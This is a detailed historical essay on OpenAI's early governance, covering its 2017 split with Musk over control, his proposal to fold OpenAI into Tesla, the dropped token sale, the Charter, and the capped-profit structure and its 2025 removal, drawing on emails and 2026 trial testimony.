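They told Musk that they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable". But they said they had been "careless" about what control of the company would mean for the world, because planning for success had seemed hubristic. The proposed structure, they wrote, gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had shown them that it was extremely important to him. They cited his wish to be chief executive of a company he did not want to run. They feared that he would keep control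 once the company made real progress, whatever he intended now. They also rejected the idea that they could restrain him by leaving, because a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it.

They then applied the case against DeepMind to Musk himself. He was afraid that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they wrote that they shared the fear. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when other structures would avoid the danger. Catching up with Google was meant to prevent a concentration of power, so a company that gave Musk such power would defeat the purpose even if it won.

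Brockman and Sutskever also criticized Altman in the letter. They credited him with holding firm on long-term control when they had been ready to ignore it, but said they had not been able to fully trust his judgment because they did not understand what he wanted. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals".

They proposed no alternative structure and asked for all four to meet that day. Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them to either do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and he suspended his funding. At 3:08 he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

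Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI's post timestamps this email to the same minute as Musk's first reply, but the court exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* dates it to 9:17 the next morning.

### The two accounts at trial

Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk told the jury in April 2026 that his partners "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously." He thought they had been "somewhat disingenuous" and really wanted a for-profit in which they held as much of the stock as possible. He said his own majority was meant to dilute quickly as investors joined, and PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reports that he said the same of his four seats out of seven. He blamed Altman, who he said had supported the proposal at first and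 then, as Musk understood it, persuaded Brockman and Sutskever to oppose it.

OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, said in his opening statement that the case existed because Musk "didn't get his way", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Savitt argued that Musk used his promises of money to bully the others, and that his concern was beating Google, whether or not OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman testified that he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's insistence on complete control. He also thought Musk's division of the shares undervalued Brockman's and Sutskever's work.

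The letter supports part of Musk's account. In it, the writers admitted that they had withheld several concerns during the talks for fear of losing him, that they had realized their mistake only the day before, and that Altman had resisted when they had not. After weeks of friendly discussion, and after registering a company, Musk could reasonably feel that the others had backed out. But Zilis had already called the central objection non-negotiable on 28 August, and Musk's plan of 13 September did not resolve it.

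His claim about their greed is weaker. People trying to get as much stock as possible would not normally offer someone else a majority or write that they were happy to give up their equity. Brockman's journal shows that he thought about his own fortune that summer, and the offer to give up equity may have been partly flattery. Even so, they asked for shares well below Musk's.

### What broke the deal

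By mid-September the founders had settled, or nearly settled, most of the questions involved in raising money to keep pace with DeepMind. They all wanted investors, and they had a legal form and a registered company. Published emails written after 28 August contain no further dispute over the size of the first raise. The founders were still a few percentage points apart on equity.

The deal failed because Musk's partners wanted a binding end to his control, and he said only that he expected it to end. If he had agreed in writing to give up his board majority by the end of 2019, their main objection would have disappeared, and by his own account he would have lost little by agreeing. The letter's other complaints, about buying Cerebras through Tesla and about Altman's motives, seem negotiable. Brockman and Sutskever described the Cerebras complaint as one of "a few smaller concerns".

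Musk's temper also played a part. The letter was a request for a meeting, and he ended the talks before one could take place. His partners might have proposed a time limit he could accept, or his contest with Altman for the top job might have caused the company to fail later anyway.

In September 2017, everyone involved took Google's lead seriously, but nobody treated it as urgent enough to give way on control. They preferred having no company to having one under the wrong person. Brockman and Sutskever rejected Musk's terms even though they believed that joining forces with him gave them their best chance of success. Musk believed that OpenAI was outmatched, but he withdrew his money anyway.

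### Back to the nonprofit

On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not "go off doing something else". Altman was also content to keep the nonprofit, but he had lost a good deal of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he found inconsistent and at times childish. He was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. By then almost all the staff had heard that the for-profit was not happening.

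According to OpenAI, Zilis reported in early October that Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and signing a non-solicit agreement, which would bar them from recruiting colleagues if they left. Musk was now asking for more control with no equity at stake, which is further evidence that control had been the main issue. Brockman and Sutskever considered the terms but never accepted them, because they doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough money and because Musk would remain free to start a competitor.

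They also asked Zilis whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible. She said Musk had told her it could be, but not for six to nine months, while he was busy increasing Model 3 production. A few weeks later, Musk told them it was a "happy accident" that the for-profit had fallen through, since it could never have raised enough money. He had started to favor putting OpenAI inside Tesla.

In his journal entry for 6 November, Brockman ranked the ways forward. His first choice was a B-corp "w/ appropriate control structure", his second was a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding", and his last was to quit with Sutskever and do "our own thing". He also wrote that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. He admitted that "the true answer is that we want him out", although Sutskever felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to make the nonprofit work.

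Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited the September message about continuing with the nonprofit when she sent Musk's fraud claims to trial in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). She also cited Brockman's November note that a promise of commitment would be "a lie" if they were setting up a B-corp three months later. The two documents do not prove that the September message was false when Zilis sent it. Zilis was reporting what Brockman and Sutskever wanted two days after the talks collapsed, and they never gave the guarantee she mentioned. But by November they preferred a company again, and Brockman expected they could not create one "without a very nasty fight". They decided to try raising money for the nonprofit first.

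## Musk's proposal to fold OpenAI into Tesla

After the talks about a for-profit company collapsed in September 2017, Musk proposed that OpenAI become part of Tesla. According to OpenAI, within weeks he told the other founders that this was the only way to accomplish its mission. The laboratory would have had an immediate budget of $1 billion, growing exponentially.

A billion dollars was about 19 times what OpenAI spent in 2018 and more than DeepMind's total costs that year. On paper, the merger would have immediately closed the spending gap with DeepMind.

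The $1 billion figure comes from a 2024 OpenAI post, and none of the published messages from 2017 contains the offer. But Brockman's notes from that November record Musk boasting that he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week, adding, "have you seen that company's financials?" Tesla lost almost $2 billion in 2017, so the money for AI would have had to come from investors in a carmaker.

### A laboratory inside Tesla

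Musk seemed ready to build an AGI laboratory at Tesla with or without OpenAI, and Altman was fairly relaxed about that. According to notes from 6 November 2017, Altman suggested telling Musk that they wanted to carry on with OpenAI and that an effort inside Tesla was "ok". They could revisit the question if the two became "weirdly competitive". He wanted Musk to stay on the board and "not go to war", and thought Tesla might get the hardware built.

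Brockman asked why they should accept a similar effort at Tesla, and Sutskever did not want Tesla to be their only strategy. Altman said he "could imagine a way that works", depending on how reliant OpenAI would be. He was open to a laboratory at Tesla alongside OpenAI, but the notes do not show him agreeing to a merger.

Zilis described Musk's side of these plans when she testified on 6 May 2026. Late in 2017 Musk had written to her that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a successful force if I focus on TeslaAI", according to FT中文网's *Elon Musk tried to recruit Sam Altman for role at Tesla*. Zilis sketched an event to announce that Tesla was building a "world-leading AI lab (?)" to rival DeepMind and Facebook. By early 2018 she had listed nine ways to reach AGI, most involving Tesla. One was for Altman to run Tesla's AI work, and another was for Tesla to hire Hassabis for the same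 job, although Musk had backed OpenAI largely to keep Hassabis from reaching AGI first.

Musk also considered making OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary and giving Altman a seat on Tesla's board. Zilis testified that "there was a time where that was on the table", around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026).

Musk was prepared to take some of OpenAI's people if it would not join Tesla as a whole. OpenAI's lawyer cited emails in which Musk planned to "move people from OpenAI to Tesla", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. In early 2017 Musk had asked OpenAI for help with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and Brockman, Sutskever and Karpathy were among those who spent significant time on it. He then hired Karpathy, OpenAI says.

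### Karpathy's case for Tesla

On the afternoon of 31 January 2018, after seeing Karpathy's chart of conference papers, Musk emailed OpenAI's leaders that he could think of only two paths: a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". (According to OpenAI's timeline, he said that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla, but that statement is not in the email.) Five minutes later he asked Karpathy what made sense. Karpathy replied just before midnight, and about four hours later Musk forwarded the reply to Brockman and Sutskever. He called it "exactly right" and wrote that Tesla was the only path with any hope of competing with Google, though he thought the chance of becoming a counterweight was small even then.

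Karpathy worked for Musk and had suggested Tesla to him before, so this was hardly an outside opinion. His email, reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, is still the most complete written argument for the merger.

Karpathy began with compute, which he strongly suspected was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient". He reasoned that progress came mainly from compute, data and infrastructure, while the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. OpenAI's later language models improved with more compute, which supports his view that it was necessary. But it is doubtful that compute was sufficient, because those models also relied on the transformer, which was only seven months old when he wrote.

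He next warned that OpenAI's published research might be helping Google. This is a good reason to publish less, but OpenAI could do that without joining Tesla. In the charter it released that April, it predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

Karpathy also considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. He conceded that this would probably attract a lot of investment. But building a product from scratch would take a long time and "steal focus from AI research", and investors might push the company in the wrong direction.

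The worry about products applies equally to Musk's own plan. At Tesla, OpenAI's researchers would have helped finish a self-driving car before its sales could pay for AGI. OpenAI later built products, and ChatGPT, released less than five years after his email, brought in revenue and far more investment.

That left a large company as the source of money. Karpathy thought that Apple and Amazon had "incompatible company DNA", and he did not mention Microsoft, which invested a year and a half later. He compared Tesla to a rocket. The first stage, already built, was the Model 3's supply chain, onboard computer and internet connection. The second would be full self-driving, which OpenAI's researchers could help speed up. If it worked in two to three years, Tesla would sell many more cars and trucks, its market value would rise to several hundred billion dollars (he wrote "high O(~100K)", apparently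 in millions), and the revenue would pay for AI. He saw nothing else that might reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

### Tesla's value, profits and self-driving cars

Karpathy was right about Tesla's market value but wrong about what would raise it. Tesla was worth about $60 billion when he wrote. It passed $600 billion in December 2020, within his three-year timeframe, although its cars still needed a driver's supervision. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) gives its value on 3 December 2026 as about $1.68 trillion.

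Self-driving took far longer than Musk expected. In October 2025, Axios' *Tesla posts record revenue but profit falls short* (2025) still described Tesla's robotaxi business as "nascent". By December 2026, the robotaxis were running in eight cities in Texas and Florida and had driven 10 million miles without a driver, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Tesla's reported safety figures for them begin on 22 January 2026, almost exactly eight years after Karpathy's email. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Musk was still promising unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth "next year". OpenAI's researchers might have shortened the delay by some unknown amount.

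Tesla's profits never came close to Google's. Tesla earned $1.37 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.11 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Axios and Veiga, 2026, *Earnings at Musk's Tesla fall as spending on research cuts into profit*). Its profit for a quarter would cover about eight days of the compute spending OpenAI expected in 2026.

Tesla could spend more than its profit suggests, because profit is what remains after research costs and because a company with a high share price can raise money by selling more stock. Tesla planned $25 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on AI projects, according to *Under-Oath Elon Musk Seems to Run a Different Company*. Tesla could therefore have supported a very large AI laboratory by then, mainly because investors valued the company so highly.

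Tesla would have found it much harder to fund OpenAI in the first years. Musk said in 2020 that the company had come within about a month of bankruptcy while it struggled to produce the Model 3, between mid-2017 and mid-2019. A laboratory spending $1 billion in 2018 and more in 2019 would have competed for cash with the Model 3, which was supposed to fund it.

Karpathy's claim that nothing else could reach Google's scale within a decade has not held up well. OpenAI's spending on compute reached $50 billion a year in eight years. The company still depends on investors, so it is unclear whether its funding is "sustainable".

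### Why OpenAI's leaders refused

Tesla's directors have a duty to its shareholders. Brockman and Sutskever had raised this duty in September 2017, when they objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla. It would matter even more if Tesla owned OpenAI. Altman testified that he did not think they could have ensured that OpenAI's mission was acted on. "Fundamentally, Tesla needs to serve its customers and sell cars," he said, according to Geo News (2026).

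According to KTVU, Brockman testified that Musk expected Tesla's shareholders to object too, telling him that they "wouldn't like it" and that the AGI work had to be secret. Such secrecy is hard to reconcile with a $1 billion budget, since Tesla spent only about $1.4 billion on all research and development in 2017. It also conflicts with the public event Zilis was planning. Musk may have changed his mind from one month to the next, but the claims about the secrecy and the $1 billion both come from OpenAI's side of the lawsuit.

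Brockman also doubted that an AGI project could avoid "being sucked into AutoPilot". He had reason to worry, because he had spent part of 2017 working on Autopilot.

OpenAI says its staff did not want to work at Tesla, though it has published no messages from them. The evidence about its leaders is better. In February 2018 Zilis wrote to Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff, that the leaders all thought Musk was "an incredible human being" but that he "really hasn't done his homework" on AI, which made them worry about working with him. She worked closely with Musk and had little reason to report an unflattering opinion of him that she hadn't heard.

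A merger would also have given Musk the lasting control that his partners had refused him in September. He was Tesla's chief executive, chairman and largest shareholder. At the trial, he argued that his control of OpenAI would have been temporary, pointing to his stake in Tesla, which has fallen from a majority to about 15 percent, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The comparison works against him because selling shares to new investors did not end his control of Tesla. He still runs the company, and its shareholders reelected him to the board in December 2026, 刘 reported.

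Musk stood to gain personally as well. On 23 January 2018, eight days before Karpathy's email, Tesla announced a plan to pay him in stock options as its market value rose in steps to $650 billion. OpenAI's researchers would have helped him earn those options if they had made self-driving work. He had feared Google since at least 2015, so the fear need not have been a pretext, but his financial interest made him a poor judge of whether OpenAI should become part of Tesla.

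Nobody seems to have worked out what would happen to the charity, and the published emails about the merger do not discuss it. A nonprofit cannot simply give its assets to a carmaker, so Tesla would have had to pay for them or hire the staff and leave an almost empty organization behind. Karpathy had used the word "attach" in the email Musk called exactly right. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk at the trial whether he had proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, Musk answered, "I'm not sure what you mean by attach."

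### How much the refusal cost

Brockman and Sutskever preferred even the nonprofit to Tesla, which showed that they were willing to have much less money rather than work inside Musk's company.

They still did not want to fall behind. In his reply to Musk on 31 January, Brockman proposed custom chips, a "massive AI data center" and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. But he also wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and did not want OpenAI to take part in a "down-to-the-wire race". He wanted OpenAI to win, but set conditions on how it won and who would be in charge.

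OpenAI lost little in the short run by refusing to join Tesla. Brockman thought in November that more money would not make OpenAI move faster right then. According to OpenAI, Reid Hoffman had covered salaries and operating costs when Musk withheld his payments. The merger would also have slowed the work, whatever its budget, if many researchers had quit rather than move to Tesla.

The founders therefore put control ahead of keeping pace with DeepMind while they still hoped to find the money elsewhere. They never had to choose between joining Tesla and closing the laboratory, so it is hard to know which they would have chosen.

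### Musk leaves OpenAI

Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff at a meeting on 20 February 2018. OpenAI announced that his departure would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's growing work on AI. By OpenAI's account, he told the staff to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year. He said he would do advanced AI research at Tesla, which he believed was the only way to get that much money.

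Brockman testified that Musk said in his speech that there was "no hope" for OpenAI and that he would not work on safety at Tesla, because catching up mattered most. Brockman recalled him saying, "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose."

Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, told Musk at a staff meeting that racing toward AGI seemed reckless. Achiam testified that Musk called him a "jackass". Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, later gave Achiam a golden trophy that read "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam and Brockman both own valuable stakes in OpenAI, but the whole staff attended the meeting they described. At least some employees objected to the race itself, so a different owner with the same plan might not have won them over.

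Altman said Musk's departure boosted morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Zilis called it a "weird halfway breakup", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. She asked Musk whether to stay "close and friendly to keep information flowing" or begin to distance herself, and he chose "close and friendly". On 25 March she reminded him that he was technically still a director and had to send a resignation. In the same update, she told him that Karpathy had three job candidates and was drafting an announcement about a "full-stack AI lab".

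Tesla did not become the rival to Google that Musk had described. When he started an AGI company, xAI, in 2023, he kept it separate from Tesla. *Under-Oath Elon Musk Seems to Run a Different Company* reports that he testified in 2026 that Tesla had no plans to pursue AGI, about a month after he said publicly that it would be one of the companies to build it. Tesla may still acquire an AGI laboratory, because it is discussing a merger with SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026. 刘 reported that the two companies had not reached an agreement as of December.

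### The 0 percent forecast

On 26 December 2018 Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX. He added that he really hoped he was wrong.

This forecast was conditional on no dramatic change in resources, and OpenAI took investors' money within three months, so its later success does not simply refute the forecast. OpenAI's March 2024 post leaves out the condition. It says Musk put the probability of success at 0 around the time he left, but the email it cites from him is from December.

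In the same email, Musk claimed that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, according to KTVU, or roughly $1 billion a year up to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. With that money OpenAI built GPT-3 and ChatGPT and moved ahead of Google in language models. Musk overestimated what OpenAI needed to become relevant, but he was more accurate about the cost of staying relevant, given OpenAI's computing budget for 2026.

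## From the planned token sale to the capped-profit company

By the time Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI's leaders had dropped one plan for raising billions and started on another. They needed far more money than donors had given, but they did not want to give anyone the control they had refused Musk. They took a little over a year to find an arrangement they thought met both conditions.

### A $10 billion token sale

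In an initial coin offering (ICO), a group creates digital tokens and sells them to the public. Speculators poured money into ICOs in the late 2010s, and many of the projects collapsed soon after raising it, according to Kubinec's *Elon Musk likes Bitcoin* (2026). A token need not give its buyer a share of the company or a vote. This must have been attractive four months after the quarrel over board seats, because the public could supply the money while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge.

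According to OpenAI, Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 that it should raise $10 billion through the token sale, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. He told the others that they had solved the long-term funding problem. The target matched Sutskever's upper limit for the cost of AGI hardware and was about 200 times what donors gave OpenAI that year.

Nobody has published the terms of the tokens. In March Zilis referred to the abandoned plan as an ICO or "instrument to purchase compute in advance", which suggests buyers would have paid for computing time that OpenAI would deliver later. If so, they would have been customers rather than owners. But OpenAI would have raised money for compute by promising compute to other people, and at some point it would have had to choose between using that compute for its own research and delivering it to the token holders.

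The plan met objections within days. On 21 January Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the ICO and its possible unintended effects, but he did not list them. He planned to consult the whole staff in confidence the next day because he thought their support was important. He seems to have taken the objections seriously, since in September he had complained that Brockman and Sutskever were telling the team too much about the talks with Musk, and now he was willing to consult everyone.

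Musk ended the matter on 31 January, writing that he had considered the ICO and would not support it because it would cause "a massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI and everyone associated with it. Brockman replied that this matched "the evolution of our own thinking".

Each side later emphasized the part of this story that suited it. In a November 2024 court filing, Musk's lawyers said that Altman and Brockman had proposed the ICO and that Musk had stopped it, according to CryptoSlate's *Court filings reveal Elon Musk blocked OpenAI’s ICO plans*. OpenAI emphasizes that he first agreed to it. No published message from mid-January records his agreement, but Altman's warning on the 21st reads like an update on a plan that Musk already knew about and had not vetoed. If OpenAI's account is right, Musk was then willing to accept a for-profit subsidiary without being its majority owner.

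When a lawyer raised the ICO at the trial in April 2026, Musk said of cryptocurrencies that "some of them have merit, but most of them are scams". In 2018 he had objected to the ICO on reputational grounds. He rejected it even though he thought OpenAI was certain to lose to Google and had reportedly considered the plan a solution two weeks earlier. The safety team also had doubts, and neither they nor Musk thought falling behind Google was a good enough reason to take money regardless of its source.

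### From fifty times to a fixed maximum

Altman was already working on a structure that did not need a public offering. On 25 March Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies were interested in investing, according to an update reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. OpenAI would cap their return at 50 times their investment and pay it only if OpenAI reached "some semblance of money-making AGI".

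Zilis added that the companies seemed willing "just for access reasons", presumably meaning early use of OpenAI's technology. This helps explain how the cap could work. A venture capital fund invests to make money, so a cap on its profit makes the investment less attractive. A large technology company may care more about getting the technology before its competitors do, so a cap would matter little to it. But access is also a kind of influence. An investor that wants the technology has a strong interest in what OpenAI builds and whom else OpenAI lets use it, and a cap on profits doesn't reduce that interest.

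By 23 April the plan had changed to selling "equity that has a fixed maximum return" through what Zilis called a "rather unique subsidiary structure". Altman hoped to move on a first round within four to six weeks, with money from Hoffman and perhaps from large companies.

According to Altman's testimony, the board approved the subsidiary and an offering of equity after Musk resigned. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it made the decision in 2018. The public learned of the new company in March 2019, about nine months after Altman's target date.

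### The Charter

While Altman was designing the investment, OpenAI was also drafting its Charter, which set out its obligations to people other than investors. Altman sent Musk a draft on 2 April 2018, and Musk replied within the hour, "Sounds fine." OpenAI published the Charter that month, according to Willison (2026).

OpenAI clearly expected outside money when it wrote the Charter, a short statement of principles. The Charter says that OpenAI will need "to marshal substantial resources", that its primary duty is to humanity, and that it will try to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

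In its best-known passage, the OpenAI Charter warns that a race in the last stage of AGI development might leave no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

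OpenAI's Charter argued that the organization had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI turned out, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

These two commitments are compatible if they apply at different times. OpenAI would compete while the outcome was open and stop once a responsible project was about to succeed. Being at the cutting edge would also make its help more useful, since a laboratory years behind would have little to offer.

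The Charter's promise to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival and help it win was difficult to apply because OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified. Its founders distrusted the most likely candidate, DeepMind, although DeepMind's founders also wanted to keep AGI out of any single company's hands. If DeepMind qualified, OpenAI would have to help it, and the case for raising billions to beat it would be much weaker. Otherwise, it is hard to think of another laboratory in 2018 to which the promise could have applied.

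The trigger also depends on a forecast that laboratories find very hard to make, as Sutskever's missed dates show. A company that has raised money by promising to reach AGI has a strong incentive to estimate a rival's chances at 45 percent instead of 55.

The promise still gave employees and outsiders a written standard to hold OpenAI to, and gave investors warning that the laboratory might give up the race. But OpenAI's newer principles contain nothing like it, as Euronews points out in *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

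### Enough money for two years

On 17 December 2018, Altman assured Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". He also offered to talk about fundraising in person, because he preferred not to discuss it by email.

The nonprofit's cash could not have lasted that long, so Altman was probably counting on the first investors, whose round he reported as complete eleven weeks later. The remark is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI could have carried on without them, but better evidence of how much outside money it needed at first. Altman testified that the offering kept the company moving forward but fell "far short" of the capital it wanted, in the words of The Mendocino Voice. If his December estimate included that round, a fairly small investment would have paid for rapid growth until about the end of 2020.

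OpenAI could have reached that date without billions of dollars, but it wanted the money so that it could grow faster than the "aggressive growth" Altman already had in mind. It began looking for investment almost at once, and by 6 March 2019 Altman was telling Musk about talks over a "multi-billion dollar investment".

### What OpenAI said in March 2019

OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March. The first reason OpenAI (2019) gave in the launch post for needing more money was its experience that "the most dramatic AI systems use the most computational power". It forecast that it would "need to invest billions of dollars in upcoming years" in large-scale cloud computing, "attracting and retaining talented people", and "building AI supercomputers".

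Altman had sent Musk a draft five days earlier that gave different reasons. In the draft, which began with competition, OpenAI had "needed to scale much faster" than planned because of "the exponential growth of compute investments in the field". In the published version, OpenAI had "decided to scale much faster". The published version also left out that OpenAI had been unable to raise so much as a nonprofit, and that it feared becoming an ordinary for-profit would mean giving up the mission. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the post, wrote instead that "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance".

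They may have changed the wording only to sound more confident. Still, "needed" implies that rivals had forced the laboratory to grow, while "decided" implies that it had chosen to. The published version fits the December email better. Neither version mentions Google or DeepMind, although Musk, Brockman and Karpathy had focused almost entirely on them in their emails about money a year earlier.

In the post, OpenAI said it intended to work only on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to figure out how to make a return for investors once it had created safe AGI. The draft had allowed for licensing income in the meantime, but the final post did not mention it. Altman told Musk that all the investors understood "they should never expect a profit".

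### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share in the profits but do not manage the company. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners.

Control therefore stayed with the nonprofit's board, which had eight members at the launch. Three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company. The other five were Hoffman, Karnofsky, Zilis, the Quora founder Adam D'Angelo and the technology executive Tasha McCauley. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, so at most three on a board of eight. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay out money to investors or employees.

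Hoffman was a director, and his charitable foundation led the first round with Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm. The post did not make clear whether the foundation's investment counted as a stake under the rule. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had never owned equity in the company, but at the trial Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with an indirect interest he had held through another firm.

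Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a race, and warned that this could reduce investors' payouts to nothing. According to Altman's 2022 message, the board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it.

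The cap applied to each limited partner separately, at a multiple negotiated in advance. For the first round, it was 100 times the investment, twice the figure Altman had discussed in March 2018. OpenAI justified the multiple by the risks it faced and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. The change of investors may also explain the increase, since early access to OpenAI's models was less useful to a venture capital firm than to a technology company.

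Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The table shows what would happen to that investor's share of the profits.

| Investor's share of profits without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million (a loss of half the investment) | Nothing |
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing |
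| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

In *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (2025), the Bloomberg columnist Levine described the investors as holding claims to different streams of cash from the company's future profits. That is more accurate than describing their stakes as ordinary shares, which have no upper limit on returns. The stakes still helped with hiring, because OpenAI could now offer researchers something like startup equity.

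Musk's only request was that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new company. Altman replied seven minutes later, "on it".

### How much the cap protected

OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. If it was right, nearly all the wealth from AGI would go to a charity, and investors would have no financial reason to push for more profit once they reached their caps. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the cap and the Charter's promise to assist a rival as two ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. Musk testified that the cap was why he saw no reason to sue in 2019.

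A cap of 100 times the investment is very high. An investment would have to grow by 58 percent a year to reach it in ten years, or by 26 percent a year to reach it in twenty. Below the cap, an investor in OpenAI LP had the same reasons to want profit as an investor in any other startup. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted in 2019 that the cap was much of a constraint.

The total that investors could receive also rose with every dollar OpenAI raised. If it raised $10 billion at an average cap of 20 times, investors could receive up to $200 billion before all of them reached their caps. OpenAI argued that it needed a great deal of money to keep pace with DeepMind, but the more it raised, the longer the nonprofit would have to wait for its share.

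The cap transferred the incentive to earn enormous profits to the nonprofit, which was supposed to put safety first but would have received everything above the limit. A charity may spend the money better than shareholders would, but its directors could still be tempted to take risks for a windfall they believed would benefit everyone.

The cap determined who would get the money. The board's control, the voting rule and the agreements that investors signed protected decisions about what to build and when to release it. On paper, these protections were stronger than the cap because they applied from the first day, while the cap mattered only after an extraordinary success. The board used its power in November 2023, when it fired Altman. He came back within days, and he testified that one of his conditions was that the old board leave. By then the company depended so heavily on its chief executive,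 staff and investors that the directors could not enforce their decision.

The cap was a real concession, however. In 2017 the founders had discussed a public benefit corporation whose shareholders could have profited without limit. Unlike that plan, OpenAI LP capped investors' returns and gave them no say in electing the board. The cap would matter most if AGI turned out to be as valuable as the founders thought, the case they claimed to be planning for.

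### The end of the cap

OpenAI had reserved the right to change the arrangement "as the world changes". In May 2025 Altman told employees in a letter, published by OpenAI (2025), that the company would move to ordinary stock. He wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies. He expected the company to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to supply its services to everyone. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that more capital would make it easier to buy other companies and do "other normal things companies would do".

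This makes economic sense. Competition tends to reduce profits, so a company with many strong rivals is less likely to earn the enormous sums the cap was meant to capture, and investors can take their money to a rival that has no cap. In 2019, at least in the draft announcement, OpenAI gave the growth of spending in the field as a reason to accept investors on limited terms, but six years later it gave competition as a reason to remove the limit.

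OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company's stock. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, though most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman defended the result as the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry" (Taylor, 2025). Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the change removed the profit caps, so every shareholder's stake can grow without limit.

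Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose that investors and employees could have claimed up to $1 trillion under the old caps, and that the nonprofit received nothing until they had. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms, but a 26 percent stake would bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The two arrangements are equal at about $1.35 trillion. (The real total of the caps is not public, and the Foundation's percentage will fall if OpenAI issues more shares.)

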